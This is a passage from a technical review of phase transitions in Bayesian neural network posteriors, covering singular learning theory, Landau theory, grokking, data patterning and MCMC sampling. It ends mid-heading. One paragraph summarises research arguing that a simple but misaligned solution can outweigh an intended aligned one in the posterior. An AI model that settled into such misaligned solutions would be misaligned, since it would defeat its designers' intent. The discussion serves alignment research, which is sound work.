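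As β increased, redundant hidden units became inactive and the regression matrix lost rank. Near these changes, β times the variance peaked. At low β the posterior is close to the prior, under which all the units have random weights and count as active. As β increases, the data suppress the units that the true function does not need. This does not contradict the singular model selection principle, which usually predicts more complex solutions at higher nβ, because the number of active units is not a learning coefficient and the large-n formula does not apply at such low nβ.

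The peaks also don't prove that there are competing phases, because a peak can appear even in a regular model. Multiplying the variance by β makes the measured quantity small at low β, and the variance usually falls at high β, so the quantity can peak in between. With a single parameter u, an excess loss of u² and a standard normal prior, β times the variance of u² peaks at nβ = 1/2, although there is only one solution. The experiments, which Plummer describes as illustrative, show that the posterior changes most quickly over certain ranges of β, but not that two phases exchange rank.

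*The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) gives an exact condition for one kind of collapse in a variational approximation to the posterior of a linear network with M hidden units. The approximating distribution has a mean for every weight, and all these means are zero when the temperature T is at least τ/√M, where τ does not depend on M. Non-zero means improve the fit at most in proportion to the size of the function they produce, but the penalty for departing from the prior is at least T√M times that size, up to a constant. Above the threshold, the penalty always exceeds the improvement in fit. Wider networks therefore collapse at lower temperatures. This collapse is a property of the approximation, and the exact posterior can behave differently.

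*Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (Lin, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) also reports a phase transition in a parameter called β, but this β is a weight between two losses, not an inverse temperature. Both losses measure the fit of a distribution over parameters. The first, weighted by β, is the average log loss of the individual parameters, which leads to ordinary Bayesian inference. The second, weighted by 1 − β, is the log loss of their averaged prediction, which can reward parameters for specialising in different data points. The result is therefore the ordinary posterior only at β = 1.

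They predict that, for large n, the distribution concentrates at one parameter when β is above a critical value and stays spread out below it. The critical value is 1 − 1/γ, or zero if that is negative, where γ is the largest ratio, over all directions in parameter space, of the variance of the log-likelihood's slope to the log-likelihood's average curvature. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, these two quantities are equal, so γ = 1 and the critical value is zero.

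Lin and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression that could not represent the true distribution. They estimated critical values of 0.300, 0.255 and 0.234 for sample sizes n of 200, 1,000 and 5,000. The distribution concentrated above these values and stayed spread out below them, and the change became sharper as n grew. An ordinary tempered posterior has no such transition in this regression, because at any fixed positive β it concentrates around the single best parameter as n grows.

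## Transitions in the statistical physics of large networks

So far the network has stayed the same size while the data, the prior or the temperature changed, and posterior mass has shifted smoothly between phases. Physicists usually define a phase transition more strictly. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the standard definition, a point where the free energy is not analytic, and notes that no finite system has one. A litre of water is finite too, but its boiling looks abrupt because it contains more than 10²⁵ molecules. A second line of theory obtains abrupt transitions in Bayesian learning by letting the network or its inputs grow with the data.

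### Order parameters and Landau theory

A control parameter is a quantity, such as temperature or the number of training examples, that can move a system between phases when it changes. An order parameter is a number q that differs between the phases, such as the magnetisation of a magnet. In a network, it can be the overlap between a learned feature and the true one, which is 0 if the network has learned nothing about the feature and 1 if it has learned it perfectly.

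We can cut parameter space into thin slices, each containing all the parameters with nearly the same value of an order parameter q. If q is suitably chosen, the local free energy of a slice in a large network has the form Λs(q), where Λ grows with the size of the system and s does not. The posterior density of q is then proportional to exp(−Λs(q)). As Λ → ∞, all the posterior mass collects at the lowest point of s.

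Landau theory, named after the physicist Lev Landau, studies how this lowest point moves as a control parameter r changes. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, explain it with two polynomials. With convenient coefficients, the simpler one is

s(q) = ½rq² + ¼q⁴.

For positive r, s has its minimum at q = 0. For negative r, it has two minima, at ±√(−r), so q moves away from zero continuously. The transition is therefore second-order, as in Ziyin and Ueda's networks with one hidden layer. Just before the transition, s is nearly flat around zero and q fluctuates widely, with a variance of about 1/(Λr).

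A first-order transition needs minima that compete at a distance:

s(q) = ½rq² − q⁴ + ½q⁶.

At r = 1 this equals ½q²(1 − q²)², which is zero at q = 0 and at q = ±1. The lowest point is at q = 0 when r is above 1 and near q = ±1 when r is just below 1, so q jumps as r falls below 1. The point q = 0 remains a local minimum until r reaches 0, and fluctuations around it give little warning of the jump.

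For finite Λ the change is smooth. Near r = 1, the log odds between the two phases change by Λ/2 per unit of r, so a phase goes from 10% to 90% of the mass over a range of about 8.8/Λ in r. This range is about 0.09 for Λ = 100 and 0.0009 for Λ = 10,000. A rapid change that remains smooth even in the limit is called a crossover.

### Learning to copy the previous token

Lavie and colleagues apply this theory to attention, which a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) uses to combine information from different positions in a text. Transformers often develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or part of a word) and predict the token that followed it. Lavie and colleagues study only the first layer of this circuit, which copies each token to the next position.

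In the task Lavie and colleagues study, each training sequence has T random tokens from a vocabulary of size V. The network must output the preceding token at every position except the first, where it must output the last token of the sequence. It has one attention layer with a single head, whose attention pattern is a T × T matrix giving the weight of each position in the output at each position. They integrate out the network's weights under Gaussian priors to obtain a posterior over this matrix.

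Because all positions play the same role in the task, the matrix is assumed to be a mixture of two patterns. Uniform pooling weights all positions equally, which gives the network each token's frequency but not its position. The copy pattern puts all the weight on the preceding position. The strengths of the two patterns are the order parameters, and the number of training sequences, n, is the control parameter.

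The result depends on how the network turns its attention scores into weights. Linear attention uses the scores directly, apart from a constant factor. Reversing the sign of every score and every output weight leaves the output unchanged, so the free energy is symmetric, as in Landau's simpler polynomial. At small n, both strengths are zero and the network ignores the context. As n grows, pooling appears through a second-order transition at n proportional to V², and copying replaces it around n proportional to T^(3/2) V^(1/2). The second change is a crossover because the first has already broken the symmetry. In the main example, the formulas place these changes at 23 and 322 sequences, although Lavie and colleagues describe pooling in their experiments as starting at about 100.

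Most transformers use softmax attention, whose weights are positive and sum to 1. If all scores are equal, softmax gives uniform pooling, so there is no phase that ignores the context, and copying strength is the only remaining order parameter. To raise the preceding token's weight from 1/T to 1/√T, its score must exceed the others by about ½ log T. The Gaussian prior penalises the square of this difference, so the penalty grows as log² T. On the same scale, the improvement in fit is proportional to n/T, so the two balance when n is proportional to T log² T.

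The transition is first-order because the two terms together produce two separate minima, and the lowest point jumps from weak to strong copying at about 300 sequences. There are two minima because the penalty rises steeply for the first small departure from uniform attention and then levels off, whereas the fit improves very little at first and substantially only at larger departures.

Lavie and colleagues checked the theory by training networks with Adam, a common variant of SGD, and by sampling the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient steps. Both methods showed the jump for softmax attention and the more gradual sequence for linear attention. The predicted softmax boundary also matched the drop in loss when they varied T at V = 5 and V at T = 25. All the softmax runs reached the global minimum. For linear attention, they reported only the Adam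 runs that reached it, so that comparison doesn't show how reliably training finds the minimum.

The formulas suggest that softmax needs less data than linear attention to learn copying, but the experiments are too small to show this. The predicted ratio of the data linear attention needs to the data softmax needs is √(TV) to log² T, which is 11.2 to 10.4 at T = 25 and V = 5. Each n also has its own trained network, so the jump occurs as the amount of data grows, not during a single training run.

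To derive their theory, Lavie and colleagues first take the embedding dimension (the length of the vector that represents each token) to infinity. They then divide the noise variance and the prior variances of the attention and output weights by a large number χ, which makes Λ = χT. They also replace the dataset with its population average, which is accurate when the assumed noise is large compared with the network's squared error.

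They conclude that copying in softmax attention emerges without any precursor and is intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities. This conclusion is too strong for a finite network. At finite Λ, the copying phase already has a small share of the posterior before the threshold, which a good sampler could detect. There is also a formula for the threshold in this model.

### Learning features one at a time

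Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, derive a whole series of jumps. Their data come from a true network with d Gaussian inputs and k hidden units:

y = Σ v_i σ(w_i·x) + noise of variance τ.

Each weight vector w_i is a feature, and v_i is its strength. The features are orthonormal, and the squared strengths sum to 1. "Extensive width" means that k grows in proportion to d. The Bayesian learner is given everything about this network except the features. Each feature has one order parameter, the overlap q_i between the true w_i and the same feature in a posterior sample.

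Nguyen and Barbier isolate one feature and treat the remaining uncertainty about all the others as additional Gaussian noise. If E is the network's mean squared error, feature i has the signal-to-noise ratio

ρ_i = (n/d) v_i² / (τ + E).

Its overlap is the q between 0 and 1 that maximises

ρ_i g(q) + q + log(1 − q).

Here g(q) is the average of σ(z)σ(z′), where z and z′ are standard normal variables with correlation q. It measures how much a better overlap improves the fit. The other two terms form a penalty that is about q²/2 for small q and becomes infinite at q = 1.

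The type of transition depends on how g(q) behaves near q = 0. Any reasonable activation function σ is a sum of Hermite polynomials, the first four of which are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The information exponent j is the lowest nonzero degree that appears in this sum, and g(q) grows like q^j near zero, apart from a constant.

- For j = 1, as with ReLU, a linear gain exceeds a quadratic penalty at any positive ρ. In a model with a single feature, the overlap therefore grows smoothly from the start, without a transition.
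- For j = 2, as with the absolute value |z|, gain and penalty are both quadratic. The overlap stays at zero up to a threshold and then grows continuously.
- For j ≥ 3, the penalty is larger near zero however high ρ is. The overlap can leave zero only by jumping to a distant maximum.

The function σ(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6 gives g(q) = q³. The distant maximum then rises above the value at q = 0 when ρ passes about 1.46, and the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.64.

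In a network with many features, linear regression recovers the linear part of σ almost perfectly because n is much larger than d, but this gives only the weighted sum of the features, not the individual ones. Nguyen and Barbier therefore remove the linear part, which leaves an odd function such as tanh with an information exponent of at least 3. Their theory requires the quadratic part to be zero, so it does not show that features appear in jumps for every activation function.

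As n grows, the features cross the threshold in order of strength, and each jump slightly lowers the error E. If v_i is proportional to i^(−b) with b > ½, the number of features above the threshold, k_c, grows like (n/d)^(1/(2b)), and the error is proportional to k_c d/n. For b = 1, the error falls like 1/√n while new features keep appearing. Once the network has learned all k features, which takes on the order of k²d samples, the error falls like 1/n.

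With two hidden layers, the learner recovers nothing until n is of order k_1 d, where k_1 is the width of the first layer. It then recovers the first layer and the strongest features of the second in a single jump, because neither layer can be learned without the other.

Nguyen and Barbier tested the one-layer theory with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. With d = 200, k = 100 and σ(z) = tanh(2z), the overlaps and errors they measured closely matched the predictions. But a sampler that starts at random can take exponentially long to find the learned features, so they started the first k_c features at their true values. As they acknowledge, this confirms the overlaps and the error but does not test k_c. The positions of the jumps still depend on a non-rigorous derivation. For features of similar strength, that derivation reproduces the results of Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), who studied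 networks of the same proportions.

Networks trained with Adam came close to the theoretical error when their width was near k_c, and wider ones overfitted. At large n, Adam still missed about 5% of the features, all of them among the weakest. This may be because an efficient algorithm can't find everything the data determine, or just because of the training settings.

### How the limits differ

In singular learning theory, the network is fixed while the sample size n goes to infinity. In the two large-network theories, other quantities grow as well, which changes the penalty that is traded off against the fit.

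| Theory | What grows | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | n | λ log n + c |
| Copying with softmax attention | n, T, the embedding dimension and χ | Prior cost of unequal scores, about log² T |
| Extensive-width networks | n, d and k | (d/2)[−q − log(1 − q)] for each feature |

The factor d/2 in the last row puts the penalty on the scale of the free energy. When a feature is well learned, 1 − q shrinks like 1/n, so the penalty grows as (d/2) log n. If we ignore the constraint that the features are orthogonal, this is λ log n with λ = d/2, the value for a regular model with d parameters. An unlearned feature has no penalty. The error is consistent with the same λ, since each well-learned feature adds about τd/n to the squared error, which corresponds to d/(2n), or λ/n, in log loss.

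The agreement fails at the transition. In the cubic example, the penalty just after the jump is only about 0.2d and contains no log n. The logarithm appears later, when more data have brought q close to 1. Using λ log n to predict the jump would therefore give the wrong penalty, as it did for the quartic well with a small quadratic term.

In the copying model, the penalty that determines the transition does not grow with n. The full free energy contains terms that grow like log n, but Lavie and colleagues drop them because they are smaller by a factor of χ. In terms of singular learning theory, the transition comes from differences in loss and in c, not in λ. It therefore shows the posterior trading prior probability for fit, but it isn't evidence that learning coefficients control when networks acquire new abilities.

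Only the large-network theories give true discontinuities, and even they predict a smooth shift for a finite network. In the cubic example with a single feature, the log odds change by about 0.2d per unit of log n. The shift from 10% to 90% probability spans about 11% of the critical sample size at d = 200 and about 2% at d = 1,000.

### Which theory fits a given network

Singular learning theory is best supported when there are many samples per parameter. Chen and colleagues' autoencoder had 18 parameters and switched phases at over 30 samples per parameter. The blog post *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* argues that large networks have far too few samples for the theory's large-sample limit to apply. It examines a singular model whose limit is known and finds that the limit applies only when the amount of data is roughly exponential in the size of the model. Another post,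 *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts that the limit exists for any fixed network but objects to treating it as the general theory.

Watanabe points out that the large-system limit suits models with a homogeneous structure, such as linear regression, but may not exist for hierarchical networks with complicated singularities. Both 2026 theories depend on this kind of uniformity. One assumes interchangeable positions and random tokens, and the other assumes Gaussian inputs with no preferred direction. Neither assumption holds for a language model trained on real text.

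Nobody knows how to translate between the approaches in general. There is no known formula for converting the learning coefficient of an arbitrary singular solution into a Landau free energy, and no known theorem that controls the error when n and the network grow together. The match at λ = d/2 is for well-learned features that behave like regular parameters, so it doesn't extend to the degenerate solutions that singular learning theory was developed to handle.

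There is also little evidence of sharp transitions in ordinary networks. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) looked for them in the distribution of the total loss under the posterior. At a first-order transition this distribution has two peaks, and the valley between them deepens as the system grows. The paper found no sign of this in the architectures and tasks it tested. But two peaks appear only close to the critical point. For the 5-gon and 6-gon, the predicted peaks at n = 601 are about 11 units apart, each with a spread of about 3. At n = 1,000 the 5-gon's predicted share is below 0.1%, and its peak would be invisible. A search at one sample size can therefore easily miss a transition that happens at another.

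## Choosing between solutions that fit equally well

When two phases differ in loss, the term nΔL eventually outweighs the others. But a network can also have distinct solutions that fit exactly equally well. For these ΔL is zero, and the posterior odds of B over A become

e^(−Δc) n^(−Δλ).

If B is the more complex phase, Δλ is positive and B's odds relative to A fall as a power of n. With the learning coefficients used earlier, 5 for A and 8 for B, ten times as much data lowers B's odds by a factor of 1,000. If the coefficients differ by only 1/2, it lowers them by a factor of about 3. A difference in loss changes the odds far faster. For example, a difference of 0.03 changes them by a factor of e^270 between 1,000 and 10,000 samples.

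If the learning coefficients are equal too, the odds of the phase with the higher multiplicity grow, but only as a power of log n. When the multiplicities differ by one, these odds double between 100 and 10,000 samples. If the multiplicities also agree, more data does not systematically favour either phase.

Jin (2026) applies this result to economics in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*. Jin proves that the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the lowest local learning coefficient. The posterior mass outside any neighbourhood of these parameters eventually falls at least as fast as some negative power of n.

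Jin's main example is a worker whose career has gone nowhere. The worker's model has two parameters between 0 and 1, ability q and circumstances c, and predicts two results with averages q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a known constant. The true averages are both zero. One explanation is zero ability, q = 0, with any circumstances at all. The other is that ability and circumstances both equal d and happen to cancel. The excess loss is

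½q² [(c − d)² + (q − c)²].

The first explanation is a line in parameter space and the second is a single point. At sample size n, the parameters that fit nearly perfectly form a strip of width about n^(−1/2) along the line and a disc of area about 1/n around the point. So λ is 1/2 for the line and 1 for the point, and the odds in favour of zero ability grow like √n.

For d = 1/2 and a uniform prior, Gaussian integrals give about 2.39/√n for the line and 25.1/n for the point. The odds in favor of the line are therefore about 0.095√n, which is 9.5 to 1 at 10,000 observations and 95 to 1 at a million. Below about 1,000 observations the formula means little, because the barrier between the line and the point is only about 0.001 high and the posterior covers both.

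A point can have a lower λ than a line, and so be preferred. Jin breaks λ down into contributions from the conditions that the parameters must meet. A condition contributes less if the fit worsens slowly when the parameters miss it. When the conditions act separately, each contributes 1/2 if the excess loss grows with the square of the miss, and 1/6 if it grows with the sixth power. A point with two sixth-power conditions therefore has λ = 1/3, while a line with one quadratic condition has λ = 1/2.

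Jin's main theorem assumes that all the best-fitting parameters make the same predictions, so their sample losses are identical on every dataset. If two solutions have equal average loss but different predictions, like the two mirror-image sigmoids, fluctuations of order √n outweigh the difference in complexity. The losses also have to be very close for complexity to decide between solutions. For Δλ = 3 and n = 10,000, the complexity term is 27.6, so a loss difference of 0.003 is enough to cancel it.

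### Transitions towards lower complexity

In the usual transition, which Lee and colleagues call type A, loss falls and complexity rises. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) propose that this trade-off explains why some networks first learn a general method and later specialise in the tasks they trained on. In a type B transition, the two phases have the same loss, but the learning coefficient falls and the lower-order terms rise.

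A type B transition needs a complex phase that starts with an advantage in the constant term, for example because its weights are smaller or because it has more interchangeable copies. If B is more complex and Δc is negative, B leads until

n_cr = exp(−Δc/Δλ).

Suppose Δλ = 3 and B's constant is 20 lower than A's. Then n_cr is about 786:

| n | Share of B, the more complex phase |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% |
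| 300 | 95% |
| 786 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% |

Suppose two wells have the same minimum loss, with excess loss w² in one and 1,000w⁴ in the other. The quadratic well is wider at every excess loss above 0.001, and the quartic well is wider below that. Since the posterior concentrates on parameters with excess loss below about 1/n, the quadratic well holds more of the posterior at first, even though it has the higher λ. The exact integrals are equal at n ≈ 914. Because the two λ values differ by only 1/4, the quartic well needs about six million samples to reach a 90% share.

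These transitions are harder to predict than type A transitions. An error of one unit in Δc multiplies n_cr by e^(1/Δλ), which is 1.4 for Δλ = 3 and 55 for Δλ = 1/4. They are also hard to see in the loss. In the table's example, the expected generalisation loss falls by only 3/786, or about 0.004, at the switch, compared with 0.025 in the earlier type A example. Researchers have to estimate λ to detect these transitions.

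### Grokking as a move to a simpler solution

Grokking is the best-known candidate for a transition towards lower complexity. A network that groks fits its training data early but performs badly on new data for a long time, then improves abruptly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures the delay as the ratio of the time at which the network generalises to the time at which it fits the training set.

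The standard task is modular addition. The network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by a prime p. There are only p² possible inputs, so a large network can memorise its training set. It can also learn a rule that works for all inputs.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) interprets grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high learning coefficient to a generalising one with a lower coefficient. Both solutions have almost no training loss. The paper's network has one layer of K hidden units. Each unit adds a weight for input a to a weight for input b, squares the sum and passes the result to p outputs.

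The formula for λ in each solution comes from counting the independent directions in which the weights can change the output. For memorisation, the hidden weights are assumed to stay at their random starting values while only the output weights are trained, which gives a λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For generalisation, all the weights are trained. Each unit has 3p weights, and one rescaling of them leaves the output unchanged, so λ is K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical solution.

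These formulas do not show that λ falls. In the main experiment p is 53 and K is 1,024, so the memorising solution has a λ between 2,783 and 27,136, while the formula for the generalising solution gives 80,896. Cullen and colleagues note that the generalising value is lower if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct units. With fewer than about 340 units, it would drop below the upper limit for memorisation.

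The figure of 80,896 is also too high for this task. The full addition table has 2,809 inputs with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 numbers. At most that many independent directions can change the loss, so the same counting method cannot give a λ above about 74,400. The memorisation formula leaves out the hidden weights, so the two values are not directly comparable.

The evidence that λ falls therefore comes from measurement. Cullen and colleagues trained the network on 40% of the addition table with 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC throughout, using only training data. The estimate rose to a peak while the network was memorising, then fell as accuracy on held-out data climbed. Training accuracy hardly changed during the fall. The same pattern appeared with other values of p, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. The LLC also falls in a similar way when some transformers and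 reinforcement learning agents are trained.

Average curvature, a more traditional measure of flatness, followed the LLC until the network had generalised, then rose again while the LLC kept falling to a plateau. Cullen and colleagues treat the absolute LLC values as dependent on the sampler's settings, so the estimates are evidence that relative complexity fell, but they cannot confirm the values in the formulas.

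### What the posterior can say about the delay

Grokking happens on a fixed dataset, so the posterior stays the same throughout the delay. Even if the generalising solution has most of the posterior mass, the formula n^(−Δλ) does not give the time training takes to reach it. That time depends on the path between the solutions, the noise and the step size, so tests of the Bayesian account also measure how quickly training escapes from a solution.

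Cullen and colleagues accept this distinction and study the delay empirically. They average the gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run, counting only runs that end with at least 95% validation accuracy. This average fell markedly as the learning rate increased, and so did the peak LLC. They suggest that larger learning rates steer training away from complex memorising solutions, but stress that this is an interpretation they have not derived.

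A simpler explanation is that larger steps cover the same path in fewer passes. That alone would shrink the average gap over a run of fixed length, but it would leave the ratio of the two training times roughly unchanged. The ratio would therefore be a better test of whether complexity affects the delay.

Results from another network trained on modular addition also count against a general rule. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) trained the network on 3,225 of the 16,129 pairs for p = 127, using the Adam optimiser. Learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to generalising solutions, but 0.005 led to memorisation.

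The Bayesian argument is better suited to the effect of dataset size, which changes the posterior. Tian found that networks trained on too little of the addition table memorise their training examples, while those trained on more than a threshold amount generalise. A switch in the posterior could explain this, but in Tian's account the data determine which solutions are stable end points of training, and memorising and generalising solutions are both stable only at intermediate dataset sizes. A threshold in dataset size is therefore not enough to show that posterior mass decides the outcome.

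### Changing the data to change the solution

If λ determines which of two equally good solutions training finds, raising the λ of one should make training find the other more often. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this with small transformers that classify sequences of up to 40 parentheses as correctly nested or not.

The experiments used a task that Li and colleagues designed in 2025 so that two rules classify every training example correctly. The Nested rule requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The Equal-Count rule only requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The test set consists of the sequences that the two rules classify differently, such as "))((", all of which are left out of the training set. The test score is near 1 for a network that uses the Nested rule and near 0 for one that uses the Equal-Count rule.

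Wang and Murfet first measured how giving more weight to a training example would change the LLC of each solution. This quantity, a susceptibility, can be estimated from the covariance between the example's loss and the total loss as a sampler samples weights near a trained network. They measured it for 1,024 examples in 30 trained networks, then compared the three networks that scored highest on the test with the three that scored lowest.

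Two kinds of sequence stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. More weight on them should raise the LLC of Nested.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two parentheses too many of one kind, and closing parentheses tend to run ahead of opening ones. More weight on them should raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

Both rules reject "almost nested" and "almost equal" sequences, so adding them gives neither rule an advantage in accuracy. The original training set had 100,000 correct and 100,000 incorrect sequences. For one modified dataset, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 incorrect sequences with two copies each of 18,300 new almost nested ones. For the other, they removed 67,100 incorrect sequences and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones.

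They then estimated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on each dataset. As intended, the "almost nested" data substantially raised the LLC of Nested solutions and left that of Equal-Count solutions nearly unchanged. The "almost equal" data was meant to raise the LLC of Equal-Count solutions, but it lowered the LLC of both. The LLC of Nested solutions fell much more, so the relative change still favoured Nested, as planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a method based on infinitesimal changes.

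Finally, they trained 100 new networks on each dataset, combining 10 random seeds with 10 orderings of the data:

| Training data | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The shift in the other direction was weaker. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to the rarity of "almost nested" sequences, which make up about 500 of 100,000 random sequences, compared with about 3,700 for "almost equal" ones.

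The networks retrained on the original data are a good baseline, and both shifts went in the predicted direction. But the experiment has no control dataset with the same number of synthetic sequences chosen without regard to susceptibility. The added sequences could also affect training directly. An "almost nested" sequence looks correct until its last two symbols, so a network can reject it by comparing the total counts, which is what Equal-Count does. Training on more of these sequences might therefore favour Equal-Count regardless of how the posterior changes.

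The size of the second shift doesn't match posterior odds either. If we treat mean accuracy as a rough estimate of the share of Nested networks, the odds of Nested increased by a factor of about 2.2. At n = 200,000, a change of 0.06 in Δλ would produce that increase, and a change of 1 would multiply the odds by 200,000. The original mixture is also puzzling, because a posterior at this sample size should put almost all its weight on one solution unless the terms happen to cancel.

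Small differences in loss may also matter. Both rules can reach perfect accuracy, but a network with finite weights never has exactly zero cross-entropy. A difference of 0.0001 in average loss adds up to 20 over 200,000 samples, which has about the same effect as a Δλ of 1.6. The experiment is therefore evidence that LLC measurements can help choose training data, but not that trained networks occur in proportion to their posterior mass.

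### Simple, intended and legible solutions

A solution with low λ may not be the one the designers wanted. In the parentheses task, the intended rule is Nested, yet most networks trained on the original data learned Equal-Count. *You Are What You Eat* (Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which a simple but misaligned solution has higher loss than a complex, aligned one. When data are scarce, the posterior can still put more weight on the misaligned solution, even if the loss specifies the intended behaviour perfectly. When the two solutions have equal loss on the training distribution, more data of the same kind only shift the posterior further towards the simpler one.

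Low λ also does not guarantee a mechanism that people can understand. Networks trained on modular addition often use a readable algorithm based on sines and cosines, in which each hidden unit handles a single frequency. Levine poses the open problem of whether the solutions with the lowest λ must have this form in a squared-unit network nearly the same as the one Cullen and colleagues studied. The smallest nontrivial case has p = 5 and nine hidden units. A counterexample would be a solution whose λ is at least as low but that does not use one frequency per unit.

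Equal training loss is also a weaker condition than ΔL = 0, which refers to the true distribution. The two parentheses rules satisfy ΔL = 0 because they agree on every sequence that the training distribution can produce. A memorising and a generalising solution to modular addition fit the same training examples but don't satisfy ΔL = 0, because the memorising one fails on new pairs. If it loses an average of 0.5 in log-likelihood on each new example, 20 new examples reduce its odds by a factor of about 22,000. Another memorising solution may fit the enlarged training set, but it lies in a different region of parameter space, with its own λ and c. So the formula n^(−Δλ) does not describe how the odds between memorising and generalising change as new examples arrive.

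## Finding phases by sampling the posterior

The free energy formula predicts how much posterior mass each phase holds. To measure that mass, researchers draw parameters from the posterior and count how many fall in each phase. They cannot sample a neural network's posterior directly, so they use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through parameter space that in the long run visits each region in proportion to its posterior mass.

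### Measuring phase occupancy

The procedure Chen and colleagues used for their autoencoder works for any network for which researchers have a list of likely phases. Researchers choose a range of values of n or β on both sides of the predicted switch and run several chains at each value. If they vary n, they also use several datasets at each value.

Two networks that differ only by a rotation or a reordering can have very different weights, so the next step is to remove these symmetries. Chen and colleagues rotated each network until one of its arrows pointed along the horizontal axis, then renumbered the arrows anticlockwise from there. They did this for every choice of arrow, took the smallest distance between the two networks' rearranged weights, and added the number of biases whose signs differed.

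Plummer suggests avoiding the problem by measuring only quantities that the model's predictions determine. In a mixture of two equally weighted groups with means μ and −μ, for example, the predictions determine |μ| but not μ. This rule is easy to break. Plummer's own measure of the number of active units rises from one to two when two identical units of half the strength replace one hidden unit, even though the network's output stays the same.

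A simple rule then assigns each sample to a phase, as the count of corners and positive biases did for the autoencoder. Samples that match no known phase go into an "other" category. The rule can assign a sample to a phase even when the sample is far from the solution whose loss and learning coefficient were used in the prediction, so researchers also have to inspect samples from each phase.

Finally, researchers plot the fraction of samples in each phase against n or β, averaged over datasets, with standard errors. If the "other" fraction is large, the list of phases is incomplete or the posterior is too spread out to divide this way. The comparison with theory is then also less meaningful, because the predicted fractions sum to one over the listed phases alone.

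### Chains that stay where they start

A chain usually has to pass through parameters with higher loss to move between phases. Suppose the lowest route out of a phase rises 0.02 above the phase's minimum loss. At n = 1,000, the likelihood at the top of this barrier is e^(−20), or about two billionths, of its value at the minimum. The typical waiting time for a crossing therefore grows exponentially with n. If no chain crosses during the run, the measured occupancy only shows which phase each chain started in or reached first. This happened in the autoencoder at 4,000 samples.

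A chain doesn't have to visit every symmetric copy of a solution, because all the copies count towards the same phase. Only crossings between phases affect the occupancy.

These crossings matter most near a transition. Away from the transition, one phase holds nearly all the posterior mass, so a chain that reaches this phase gives roughly the right answer even if it never leaves. At the critical sample size, the chain should spend half its time in each phase, and the accuracy of the estimated share depends on the number of crossings. With k crossings, the standard error of a 50% share is about 0.5/√k. A chain that stores 3,000 samples but crosses only ten times has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

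If all the minima are known, a sampler can jump between them directly. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, place a Gaussian at each minimum, propose new points from this mixture, and accept or reject them so that the chain still samples from the posterior. Under their assumptions, the acceptance rate approaches 100% as the posterior becomes more concentrated. But these assumptions require a positive definite matrix of second derivatives at every minimum, which excludes singular phases.

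### Sampling at several temperatures

Exchange Monte Carlo, also called parallel tempering, doesn't require a list of minima. It runs copies of the chain at a series of inverse temperatures from β = 0, where the distribution is just the prior, to β = 1. Each copy makes ordinary moves at its own β. At intervals, the algorithm proposes that two neighbouring copies i and j exchange their parameters, and accepts with probability

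min(1, exp[(β_i − β_j)(E_i − E_j)]),

where E = nL_n is the total loss. This rule preserves the correct distribution at every temperature. A copy at low β can cross barriers easily, and a series of exchanges can then carry its new parameters to β = 1. For the barrier in the example, the factor e^(−20) becomes e^(−2), or 0.14, at β = 0.1.

Thermodynamic integration uses the same series of temperatures to calculate free energies. The derivative of log Z with respect to β is minus the average total loss at that β, and Z = 1 at β = 0. Therefore

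F_n = ∫ ⟨nL_n⟩_β dβ, from β = 0 to β = 1,

where the angle brackets denote the average over the posterior at inverse temperature β. The same identity holds within a region A if the sampler rejects every move out of it. The region's free energy is then this integral plus −log(prior mass of A). Comparing two regions gives their posterior odds without any chain having to cross between them, but the regions have to be chosen in advance.

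The temperatures should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Once nβ is large, the average total loss within a phase exceeds its minimum by about λ/β. When this excess is integrated over β, each tenfold range adds the same amount to the free energy, about 2.3λ, and the whole range from 1/n to 1 adds λ log n.

Temperature methods can fail at a first-order transition. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* demonstrates this on a wide Gaussian "slab" with a "spike" at its centre. The spike is ten times narrower in every direction but holds 90% of the posterior mass. The test used a method related to exchange Monte Carlo that moves 1,000 parameter settings, called particles, together through increasing values of β. In ten dimensions, the spike has about one ten-billionth of the slab's volume, so no particle is likely to start inside it. The spike also has a negligible share of the mass at low β, and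 when that share suddenly rises, there are no particles in the spike to gain weight.

The method's estimate of log Z was too low by 2.3 (log 10) because it included only the slab, which accounts for 10% of Z. The usual measure of effective sample size did not reveal the error, since the particles represented the slab well. Exchange Monte Carlo is vulnerable to the same problem because copies at low β almost never visit a narrow phase, so they cannot pass it to copies at higher β. In the singular model selection principle, the more complex phase is usually the narrow one, so a sampler is more likely to miss it.

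### Lowering a ceiling on the loss

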